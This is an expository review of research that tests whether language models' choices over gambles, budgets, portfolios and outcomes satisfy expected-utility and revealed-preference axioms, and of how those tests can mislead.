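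The independence test mixes a third lottery into both options and checks whether the model's preference stays the same. In the sample question, Option A is a 67% chance of $30 and Option B is a 67% chance of $20, each with a 33% chance of $10 otherwise. The prompt again tells the model to maximise its gain, but any agent that likes money would choose A without that instruction, because A offers the same odds of a bigger prize. Buchak's risk-weighted agent, which makes the Allais choices, would also choose A. Only a choice between a safer lottery and a more lucrative one, like Allais's, can show that such an agent violates independence.

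Tak and colleagues include the instruction because the mixtures must be built from lotteries with a known ranking. They could instead have asked the model for its own ranking first and built the mixtures from that. In the completeness and transitivity tests, they often don't specify a goal, so those two scores are better evidence of the model's own preferences.

### When the answers vary

The axioms describe fixed preferences, but a language model samples its answers. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each with 60% probability. Its usual choices fit the ranking A, B, C. But if a researcher asks about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6), almost as often as random answers would.

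Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, therefore tested conditions on choice probabilities. Write P(A, B) for the probability that the model picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½.

This fits an agent that has one ranking and sometimes departs from it. A random utility model instead describes an agent that has a proper ranking every time it chooses, though not always the same one. Any ranking that puts A over B and B over C also puts A over C, so the probabilities must satisfy

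P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

Neither condition implies the other. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in each direction. If a language model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but no random utility model fits its choices. If it instead picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 40%, its majority choices form a cycle, so it violates weak stochastic transitivity. A random utility model still fits, because the language model could be using the ranking ABC 40% of the time and BCA, CAB and CBA 20% each. It would then have a transitive ranking every time it chose, but a researcher who looked only at the majorities would call it intransitive.

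Song and colleagues used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. One set, from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step adds 1/24 to the chance of winning and takes 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignores such small differences in probability will choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles. But the difference in probability between the first and last gambles is too big to ignore, so they may choose the better odds there, making their preferences cyclic.

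They gave every pair to ten versions of Meta's Llama models, in both orders, six formats and ten random seeds, which makes 60,000 choices. They then compared each transitivity condition with a model that allows any choice probabilities, using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. They took a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, a factor below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. Both conditions are demanding, since with five options only 12% of all sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and only 5% fit a random utility model.

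But Song and colleagues combined the choices from the two orders before the analysis. A model could therefore pass this test without reading the gambles. If it always picked the first one, it would choose each gamble 50% of the time in every pair, which satisfies both conditions perfectly.

Wasson and colleagues analyzed the two orders separately when they tested whether models rank seven kinds of moral violation, such as physical harm and disloyalty. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the random utility condition in all twelve sets of choices (six levels of severity, each in two orders), but passed when they averaged the sets. Averaging can produce a ranking that a model never followed in any single set. Wasson and colleagues also tried a stricter condition, which requires the model to follow one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Weak stochastic transitivity counts a 51/49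 split as a preference, which is lenient if someone will rely on the model's decisions.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Song and colleagues had to estimate each choice probability from 20 answers, but with many models a researcher can read it directly. Wasson and colleagues describe two situations in a prompt and ask the model to reply with only the number of the worse one. They take the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its first token and rescale them to add up to 1. One query gives a choice probability that would take many repetitions to estimate in a person, and the same prompt gives the same result every time.

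Some companies don't release these probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. The method is also unsuitable for reasoning mode, because the steps a model writes out usually settle the answer before the final token. That token may then have a probability near 100% even if another run would reach the opposite choice. To test a reasoning model, researchers have to sample whole answers many times, which takes much more computation.

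*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that token probabilities have exactly the form of a random utility model. Before sampling, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Adding Gumbel-distributed random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each score and picking the token with the highest total gives the same choice probabilities as ordinary sampling. The scores can therefore serve as utilities. At temperature 1, a 70/30 split between "A" and "B" corresponds to a utility difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Economists who study people have to estimate such differences from observed choices.

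A model's scores within a single prompt can't form a cycle, because they are numbers. This is true of any prompt, including "Pick a letter," so it is little evidence that the model's preferences are consistent. Buchanan and Foster point out that the test should be whether scores from separate prompts fit a single ordering.

In their experiments, the options are investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. To detect a bias towards one label, they list the same portfolio as both A and B, since an unbiased model should choose each label half the time. They measure completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the listed labels. Tak and colleagues' completeness score instead measures how stable the model's choices are when the order of the options changes, so the same model can score very high on one measure and very low on the other. Neither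 measures whether the model can compare the options.

The two groups also test different kinds of continuity. Buchanan and Foster move a portfolio in steps from worse than a reference portfolio to better, and check that the model's preference reverses at least once. These steps change the portfolio's return and risk, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom concerns changes in the probabilities of fixed prizes.

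### Giving the model a budget

Economists also test for consistent preferences by giving an agent money and seeing what it buys at different prices, which is called a revealed preference test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the approach from Paul Samuelson in 1938 to Sydney Afriat in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1982, whose procedures economists still use.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and an agent spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. Later, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and it spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. At the first prices, the second basket would have cost only 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8, so the agent must prefer the first basket. At the later prices, the first basket would have cost only 2 × $2 + 4 × $1 = $8, so the agent must prefer the second. If the agent likes having more fruit, no utility function can explain both purchases.

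The general condition is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y if the agent bought X when it could have afforded Y, or if a chain of such purchases links X to Y. GARP requires that if X is revealed preferred to Y, the agent never bought Y when X was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced all of them.

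Andrews proposes using theorems of this kind to evaluate language models. A researcher can generate any number of budgets and check the model's answers against each other, without human ratings or an answer key. GARP also captures everything that utility maximisation implies for the data, so if a model passes, no other test of those purchases could show that it was not maximising some utility function. Andrews makes the same case for theorems by Bruno de Finetti, on stated probabilities, and by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, on choices that depend on both beliefs and utilities. Developers could also use the size of a violation as a penalty in training. The penalty would not give the model good goals, since an agent that spends every budget on cigarettes satisfies GARP.

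Economists usually measure the size of a violation with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They shrink every budget by the same proportion until the conflicts disappear, and the index is the fraction of the budget that is left. In the fruit example, the conflict disappears when each budget falls to $8, because neither basket then costs less than the budget from which the other was chosen, so the index is 8/10 = 0.8. One can think of the agent as a utility maximiser that wastes up to 20% of its money.

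The index depends on the worst conflict in the data. One pair of purchases like the fruit example gives a score of 0.8 even if the agent makes another 48 purchases without a mistake. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes several alternatives:

- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with each other. In the fruit example it is 50%.
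- The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract from the agent. Here it is $4 out of the $20 spent, or 20%.
- The minimum cost index measures the cheapest way to break every cycle. Here it is enough to ignore one of the two comparisons, which costs $2 out of $20, or 10%.

Andrews also notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even though the choices violate GARP, if an alternative basket costs exactly as much as the agent spent. Setting prices at random avoids this flaw, because exact ties then have zero probability.

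Budget tests assume that one agent faces many budgets, so using them on a language model also requires deciding what counts as one agent. A model might reasonably have different preferences when shopping for groceries than when managing a pension, and pooling its choices from both roles could create a conflict that isn't present in either role alone. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions.

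### How easy is a budget test to pass?

Passing the fruit test is hardly evidence of rationality, because a shopper who chose at random would usually pass. Two purchases conflict only if the shopper could have afforded each one at the other's prices with money left over. At these prices, that is true of a third of each budget line, so the chance of a conflict is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and random choices pass 89% of the time.

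Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, work through a similar pair of budgets, on which 40/49 of all possible choices (82%) satisfy GARP. When they add a third good, the share rises to about 95%. They prove that, under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, if the number of purchases stays the same. This is because random spending is usually spread thinly across many goods, while violating GARP requires spending disproportionately on particular ones. A model could therefore easily pass a shopping task with fifty products by accident, even though the task may look much harder than one with two.

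More budgets make the test stronger, especially if the budget lines cross often. Researchers can also simulate an agent that chooses at random from the same budgets and compare its score with the model's. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) credit this method to Bronars (1987) in *Ever Since Allais*. A CCEI of 0.95 is impressive if random choices typically score 0.6, but not if they score 0.94.

Even a strong budget test need not test the independence axiom. GARP only requires some utility function over baskets, and an agent with Buchak's risk-weighted preferences has one. Dembo and colleagues, who studied people, dealt with this by replacing the goods with securities. Each security pays out in one of three equally likely states. They then calculated three versions of the CCEI. The first allows any increasing utility function. The second also requires the agent to respect stochastic dominance,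 which means never choosing a gamble when a better one is available whatever its attitude to risk. The third requires expected utility,

U(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ⅓u(x₁) + ⅓u(x₂) + ⅓u(x₃),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the payouts in the three states. An agent whose only fault is violating independence would get a perfect score on the first two and a lower score on the third.

The fruit example shows why the second score is useful. Suppose each apple is a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and each pear is a ticket that pays $1 if it lands tails. The two baskets are then the same gamble, an even chance of $2 or $4. Each time, the agent paid $10 for a gamble it could have bought for $8. Each purchase is a mistake on its own, but a GARP test can only detect a problem by comparing the two.

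Tests of expected utility also benefit from a third security. Dembo and colleagues simulated agents that chose at random from 50 budgets but always respected dominance. More than 80% of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two securities, but only about 20% did with three. This is consistent with Crawford and Tian's result, which concerns GARP alone. Adding goods makes it harder to detect an agent that has no utility function, but a third security makes it easier to distinguish expected utility from alternative theories.

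A budget test with only two goods also can't distinguish incomplete preferences from intransitive ones, because every violation of GARP then includes a direct conflict between two purchases, like the one over fruit. With three or more goods, a complete but intransitive preference can produce a longer cycle with no direct conflict in it.

### Two meanings of "independence"

Several tests of "independence" examine independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns adding a third option to the menu. For example, an agent that prefers a sure $40 to a coin toss for $100 must not switch to the toss when an umbrella is added as a third option. The von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom instead concerns mixing a third lottery into both options.

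*STEER*, a benchmark of economic rationality (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), lists "Independence over Lotteries" among the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but defines it as keeping the same preference between two lotteries when a third becomes available. An agent that makes the Allais choices can pass this test if it has a fixed ranking of all lotteries, because adding an option won't change the ranking. Conversely, an agent could maximise expected utility whenever it has two options, but change its preference between them when a third is added. It would satisfy the independence axiom in every pairwise test and fail STEER's version.

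STEER's marking also departs from the axioms. Every question has exactly one correct answer. Where the axioms allow several, Raman and colleagues use the answer a risk-neutral agent would give, so a risk-averse model will lose marks on some questions.

For choice probabilities, independence of irrelevant alternatives has a stricter form, which requires the ratio P(A)/P(B) to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) presents this as a consequence of Luce's choice axiom. A sensible agent can violate it. Suppose a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a red bus on the other half. The bus company then adds an identical blue bus. The commuter still drives on half of all days but now takes each bus on a quarter of them, so the ratio of driving to taking the red bus rises from 1 to 2. A random utility model can describe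 this commuter, who feels like driving on some days and not on others.

Buchanan and Foster avoid the bus problem by adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others in return and in risk. A model should never choose it, so the ratio of choices between the original two should stay the same. Their measure still penalizes a model whose split between those two moves from 70/30 to 60/40, even though it prefers the same one as before. That model may also satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, since the test includes no mixtures.

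## Do language models obey the axioms when they choose between gambles and budgets?

Language models rarely show cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, when they choose between gambles or portfolios. They are much less reliable when a researcher swaps the order of the options, rewords the question or adds an option that nobody should want. Reasoning mode makes their choices more consistent on most tests, and usually brings them closer to maximising expected value. There is little direct evidence on whether any of them satisfy the independence axiom.

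### The first tests

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* describes an early experiment, from 2023, that gave the Allais choices to text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model violated independence in a way that is rare among people, by gambling when a sure prize was available and choosing the safer option when it was not. The model had presumably seen text about the Allais choices in training, but it was not simply copying the usual human answers.

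Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo a budget of 100 points to divide between two goods, 25 times at random prices, and checked its choices against GARP. They used four pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They repeated this 100 times for each pair, which gave 10,000 choices. The model's choices were more consistent with GARP than those of 347 Americans in a parallel experiment.

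However, a shopper who always spends 50 points on each good, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP and so gets a perfect score on this test, because someone maximising the utility function u(a, b) = a × b would buy the same baskets. A high score therefore does not show that the model compared the baskets within its budget. The model's consistency also dropped significantly when Chen and colleagues wrote prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and when they listed 11 baskets to choose from. The first change left every budget unchanged, so it should not affect an agent that maximises utility.

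Chen and colleagues also told the model to act as a woman or a man, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or an Asian or an African American. Neither these roles nor a higher temperature had much effect on its consistency. Researchers have linked the same consistency score in people to occupation, income and wealth, so a model that imitated these groups faithfully would probably have shown some differences.

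The STEER benchmark followed in 2024, but it gives credit for risk neutrality as well as consistency, so its scores are hard to compare with these results.

### Completeness and the order of the options

Tak and colleagues tested small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. In every family where they could compare models with and without reasoning, those with reasoning complied with the axioms more often. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning are often too inconsistent for economic or game-theoretic use.

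Their transcripts show that a recorded answer can have little to do with a preference. When offered $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30. When offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, it reasoned both ways about interest rates and settled on "Indifferent".

The best numbers on order come from Buchanan and Foster, who tested twelve models without reasoning in June 2026. When they offered the same portfolio as both A and B, Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite picked the same label almost every time. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical. They then gave seven open models pairs of different portfolios in both orders, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times:

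| Type of pair | Choices that position decided |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other lower risk | 14% |
| The two are about equally good, by the estimated utility function | 42% |

Tak and colleagues would count all of these reversals as violations of completeness. Position seems more like a tiebreaker, since it never outweighed a clear advantage in 1,260 comparisons. But 14% is a lot for real trade-offs. Someone who wanted a model to recommend a particular fund could sometimes succeed just by moving it up the list.

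Buchanan and Foster measure completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the listed labels. This score was at least 0.96 for ten of the twelve models, 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Transitivity

In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, Claude Haiku 4.5 satisfied transitivity in 86% of cases and the other eleven models in 96% to 100%. They scored only sets of three portfolios in which the first two answers formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so random answers would have passed half the time. Before scoring, they averaged over both orders of the options, which removes most of the position bias. When they changed the prompt to say "select" a portfolio instead of choose an option, and made a few other small changes, the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 99% to 89% and that of Qwen 3 8B from 96% to 90%.

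Song and colleagues also found few violations. They computed 600 Bayes factors from 60,000 choices by Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and only 11 were substantial evidence against transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and six of the 11 came from one format, which gave the odds as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign. Ten were evidence against the random utility condition, and one was evidence against weak stochastic transitivity.

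All 11 came from chat or instruct models. Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made these models' answers more varied. However, a model that always picks the first gamble produces even splits in this analysis, which are strong evidence for a random utility model and roughly neutral on weak stochastic transitivity. The base models' results consistently favoured the random utility model, so some of these models may have passed without comparing the gambles at all.

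Results are worse when the options are not gambles. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that the pairwise preferences of the leading models of the time often failed to form a ranking and were sometimes cyclic. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay had four small open models recommend films using a public set of ratings, and found that they violated transitivity in 5% to 13% of cases.

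### Continuity

All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested passed the continuity test perfectly, but the test is easy because a single reversal of preference is enough to pass.

A separate experiment by Tak and colleagues provides more informative data on tipping points. They offered models a choice between a sure amount, from $10 to $100, and a gamble worth between 15% less and 15% more than that amount on average. When the models answered without reasoning, their choices often barely changed as the gamble improved. This need not violate continuity, because an agent that wants a 20% premium for taking a risk would refuse all of these gambles. But some of the same models became more likely to accept a coin toss as the possible loss grew, which suggests that they were not following the question.

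### Independence

Neither Tak and colleagues' independence questions nor Buchanan and Foster's can detect an agent that makes the Allais choices. But Tak and colleagues also estimated how much weight Qwen3-4B gave to each probability, which is indirect evidence about independence. Under expected utility, a 40% chance of a prize counts for exactly 40% of the prize's utility, if getting nothing has a utility of 0. With reasoning on, the model's weights were close to the stated probabilities, so it behaved roughly as independence requires, at least for gambles with a single prize.

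Prompting the model to act afraid completely changed the estimated probability weights. Even fairly high probabilities received little weight, much as they do for Buchak's cautious agent. This may not be a real violation of independence, because a sharply concave utility function could also explain why the model hardly ever gambled under this prompt. Telling the two explanations apart would require offering the model the Allais choices.

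### Adding a third option

Violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives were the most widespread failure. On Buchanan and Foster's measure, a score of 1 means that adding a clearly worse portfolio did not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.5 means that those odds changed by a factor of three, for example from 50/50 to 75/25. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, and both Claude models scored about 0.5.

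These scores partly measure how strong a model's preferences are. On the logit scale, one extra point of expected return moved Gemma 4's choices almost forty times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's. If adding an option shrinks every preference by a tenth, the model with stronger preferences will lose more points. Buchanan and Foster's results support this reading: when they trained the same Llama model to have the same attitude to risk at three strengths, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50 as the strength increased. Strength doesn't fully explain the scores, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has strong preferences and still scored 0.80.

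Buchanan and Foster argue that adding an option mostly changes how strongly a model prefers one portfolio, not which one it prefers. Upadhyay's results for films look more serious. The four models he tested violated independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30% to 59% of cases, and a related condition, Sen's alpha, in 37% to 65%. Alpha requires that if you pick a film from a list, you still pick it when other films are removed. A recommender that picked at random would violate alpha half the time if two films remained, and two-thirds of the time if three remained.

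The four models violated Sen's beta in only 4% to 6% of cases. Beta says that if two films tie for best on a short list and more films are added, then either both must still be among the best or neither. It applies only when there is a tie, so a recommender that always names one favourite cannot violate it.

### Attitudes to risk and uncertainty

Every model that Buchanan and Foster tested was risk-averse. They estimated each model's utility for a portfolio as

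μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more risk aversion. Estimates of β ran from 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral. These differences affect what a client would end up owning. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. At β = 0.003 their utilities are 6.6 and 7.9, so Qwen 3 should take the riskier one. At β = 0.007, the estimate for GPT-4o, they are 4.8 and 2.4, so GPT-4o should take the safer one.

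For some models, though, β depends heavily on wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a terse, table-like format, β for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is almost risk-neutral. For Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 70B it hardly changed. A model whose risk aversion changes this much with the layout can satisfy the axioms in each format, but no single utility function can describe it in both.

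A developer can also train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards β = 0.0001 and another towards β = 0.0045. On new portfolios, they measured β at 0.00009 and 0.0046 respectively. Position bias almost vanished in both versions, but five of 120 chains now ended in a cycle in the more risk-averse one.

Tak and colleagues found risk neutrality instead. With reasoning on and no stated goal, their models mostly chose the option with the higher expected value, and the Qwen3 models showed little loss aversion. The difference is probably due to the task as well as to reasoning. A gamble for $100 prompts a model to multiply payoffs by probabilities, whereas finance textbooks treat a portfolio's standard deviation as a drawback. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, β fell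 for two of them and rose for the other two, and all four remained risk-averse.

The same models that readily calculate expected values avoid unknown odds. Tak and colleagues offered $30 for drawing a red ball from either an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or an urn with 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most models chose the first urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo 3 7B Instruct seemed indifferent between the urns, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

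This ambiguity aversion violates none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which apply only when the probabilities are given. It need not violate subjective expected utility either, because a model might assign red a lower probability in the second urn, or might be indifferent and always break the tie in favor of the known urn. Showing a conflict would require offering a prize for black as well and finding that the model strictly prefers the known urn both times.

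Tak and colleagues also asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell a mug, a notebook and other small items, and the highest price at which they would buy them. People usually ask more than they would pay, but on average all the models did the reverse. If a model would sell a mug for $6 and buy it for $8, a trader could repeatedly buy it for $6 and sell it back for $8, and the model would lose $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to ask for modest, fair prices.

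### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with each other and with 360 Americans on three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the amounts were gains or losses, how they presented the odds, and whether they asked for an explanation. They asked each question ten times and compared the choice frequencies with those of an agent that always maximises expected value.

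The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with expected-value choices at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. The human correlation was 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value. No leading model's choices correlated with the human choices above 0.42.

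Changing the order had almost no effect on the reasoning models and a strong effect on the conversational ones. People were more like the reasoning models in this respect and in their response to gains and losses. The measure for gains and losses is not purely a test of consistency, though, because it gives higher scores when a choice between gains reverses once the same amounts become losses. Suppose someone takes a sure $50 over a coin toss for $110, and would rather lose $50 for sure than toss a coin to lose $110. They are risk-averse both times and have broken no axiom, but they would get the lowest possible score.

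Training seems to matter more than size. Ge and colleagues compared open models that differ mainly in whether their developers trained them for mathematical reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. The two versions of Qwen3-30B and of Olmo 3 7B differed in the same way.

Asking a conversational model to explain its choice doesn't reliably improve the choice. A one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, explanations made position bias worse. Being listed first had about the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B's choices as 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return without an explanation, and about 14 with one. In Qwen 3 8B, explanations switched the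 bias from the first position to the second. A model can use an explanation to calculate, but it can also use it to justify an option it already favours.

It is hard to tell what preferences the reasoning models have from only three pairs of gambles. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula in which a value of 1 means risk neutrality, lower values mean risk aversion and higher values mean risk seeking. The value was 0.87 for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 for Olmo 3 7B Think, although both are reasoning models and the formula predicts both models' choices almost perfectly. The value for people was also 0.87, yet they chose very differently from GPT-5.1. Ge and colleagues advise caution about these estimates.

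### Described odds and past outcomes

In real decisions, an agent often sees past results instead of stated odds. Ge and colleagues therefore presented the same gambles to models in two ways. In one, the model read the odds, for example that an option had a 70% chance of paying $100. In the other, it saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from the option. Ge and colleagues call the difference in behaviour between the two the description–history gap.

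All the leading models moved away from expected value when they saw histories. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a long way. Even most of the open models trained to reason had large gaps. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value.

Sampling error may justify some of this gap. A list of 20 payoffs from an option with a 70% chance of $100 will often contain 12 or 16 wins instead of 14, and an agent that has only the list should base its choice on it. The win rate in a list is typically off by about 10 percentage points with 20 payoffs and 5 with 100. Many models chose better with the longer lists. But sampling error cannot explain why conversational models changed so much more than reasoning models. Ge and colleagues' fits suggest that many conversational models became less decisive, choosing almost at random when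 finding the odds required counting payoffs.

### Fear and anger

Tak and colleagues induced emotions in two ways. They either prompted the model to act like a person feeling an emotion such as fear, or added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations as it ran, a method called steering. Prompting Qwen3-4B with even mild fear stopped it from gambling at all, and prompting it with anger made it gamble even when the sure payment was worth more than the gamble's average payoff. Steering had smaller effects, closer to those emotions have on people, and the steered model still took better gambles more often than worse ones.

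Both methods lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly, though stronger emotions lowered it more. A model can therefore pass most of the tests while its attitude to risk changes from one prompt to the next. For example, one model calculated in its written reasoning that a moral gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, compared with one life for certain, but it chose the certain option because the prompt had told it to be afraid.

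### Why the results differ

Llama 3.1 8B appears in two of these studies, which helps to separate the effect of the task from that of the model. It broke transitivity in less than 1% of Buchanan and Foster's portfolio chains, but Upadhyay found violation rates of at least 5% for every model he tested on films, including this one. A model can compare portfolios in the same way every time because each comes with two numbers. Without such numbers for films, different features may matter most in different pairs, as they did for the academic who weighed prestige against salary.

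Prompts also differ in whether they state a goal. Tak and colleagues told models to maximise money in the continuity and independence tests, while Buchanan and Foster asked only which portfolio the model preferred. A high score is easier to get when one option is clearly better, as the results on position bias show, so a study with many close choices will find more inconsistency in the same model.

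The studies also cover different generations of models. Song and colleagues used Llama models from 2023 and 2024. Tak and colleagues used small open models, the largest of which are far weaker than the best commercial systems. Buchanan and Foster used the newest models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, but ran their main tests without reasoning. The strongest reasoning models in any of these studies, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are both from 2025 and were tested on only three pairs of gambles. The figures don't cover any models released in the second half of 2026.

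## Do a model's choices between outcomes fit one stable utility function?

Unlike gambles and portfolios, most outcomes that matter to people don't come with numbers that a model can compare, and researchers disagree about whether models have coherent preferences over these outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models do, and that larger models have more coherent preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) then tested newer models on altered versions of the same outcomes and concluded that earlier work had overstated how coherent models' preferences are.

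### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each one which state of the world it would prefer, "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually asking ten times per order at temperature 1.

The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then mostly chose new pairs of outcomes that had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

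To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. This is a random utility model in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1, a gift of $10 has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. The fraction is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the model should pick the kayak 76% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed frequencies.

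Mazeika and colleagues then tested how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. In larger models, the researchers could also predict the utilities from the model's internal activations almost as well as from its answers.

### Tests of the axioms and tests of fit

Any finite set of strict choices without a cycle fits some utility function, so a good fit is partly a sign that cycles are rare. Predicting new choices is harder, but it still doesn't test any particular axiom.

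The most direct test of an axiom was for transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets contained a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. This is strong evidence against widespread cycles, although three outcomes drawn from such a varied list usually differ a lot in value, which makes a cycle unlikely.

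Their measure of completeness is less convincing. They counted a model as more complete if it chose more decisively, but an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes also has complete preferences. They also had to interpret cases where a model gave the same letter after the options were swapped. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" both times when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently took the money when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car when it fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. Counting these cases as 50/50 made the fitted utilities more accurate, and Buchanan and Foster also found that position mattered most in close choices. But a model that was indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders, it would have something more like a preferential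 gap. The example doesn't show which of these GPT-4o has, because it includes no amounts between $3,000 and $10,000.

The experiment with lotteries comes closest to testing independence. Mazeika and colleagues treated each lottery as another outcome, fitted a utility to it, and compared this with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their odds. The difference shrank as models grew, even for lotteries described without odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

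If the two numbers matched exactly for every lottery, the model's preferences would satisfy independence. But a mismatch wouldn't prove a violation, because a Thurstonian utility depends on how often a model picks one outcome over another, while a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility depends on which lotteries it prefers. An agent could rank every lottery by expected utility and still make mistakes at rates that imply a different utility scale. A model could also have a small average error and still make the Allais choices, because those can depend on small differences in utility.

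Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 37% of the time. This tests whether utilities fitted to forced choices also predict answers to open questions. None of the axioms requires that they do.

### How stable are the utilities?

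The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked the model for this number. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

and worked out which numbers of people gave equal utilities. Because the curve is logarithmic, small errors in utility become large errors in the exchange rate. If a is 0.5 for both countries, shifting one curve by 0.5 changes the rate by a factor of e, or about 2.7. An exchange rate therefore needs much more precise utilities than a ranking does.

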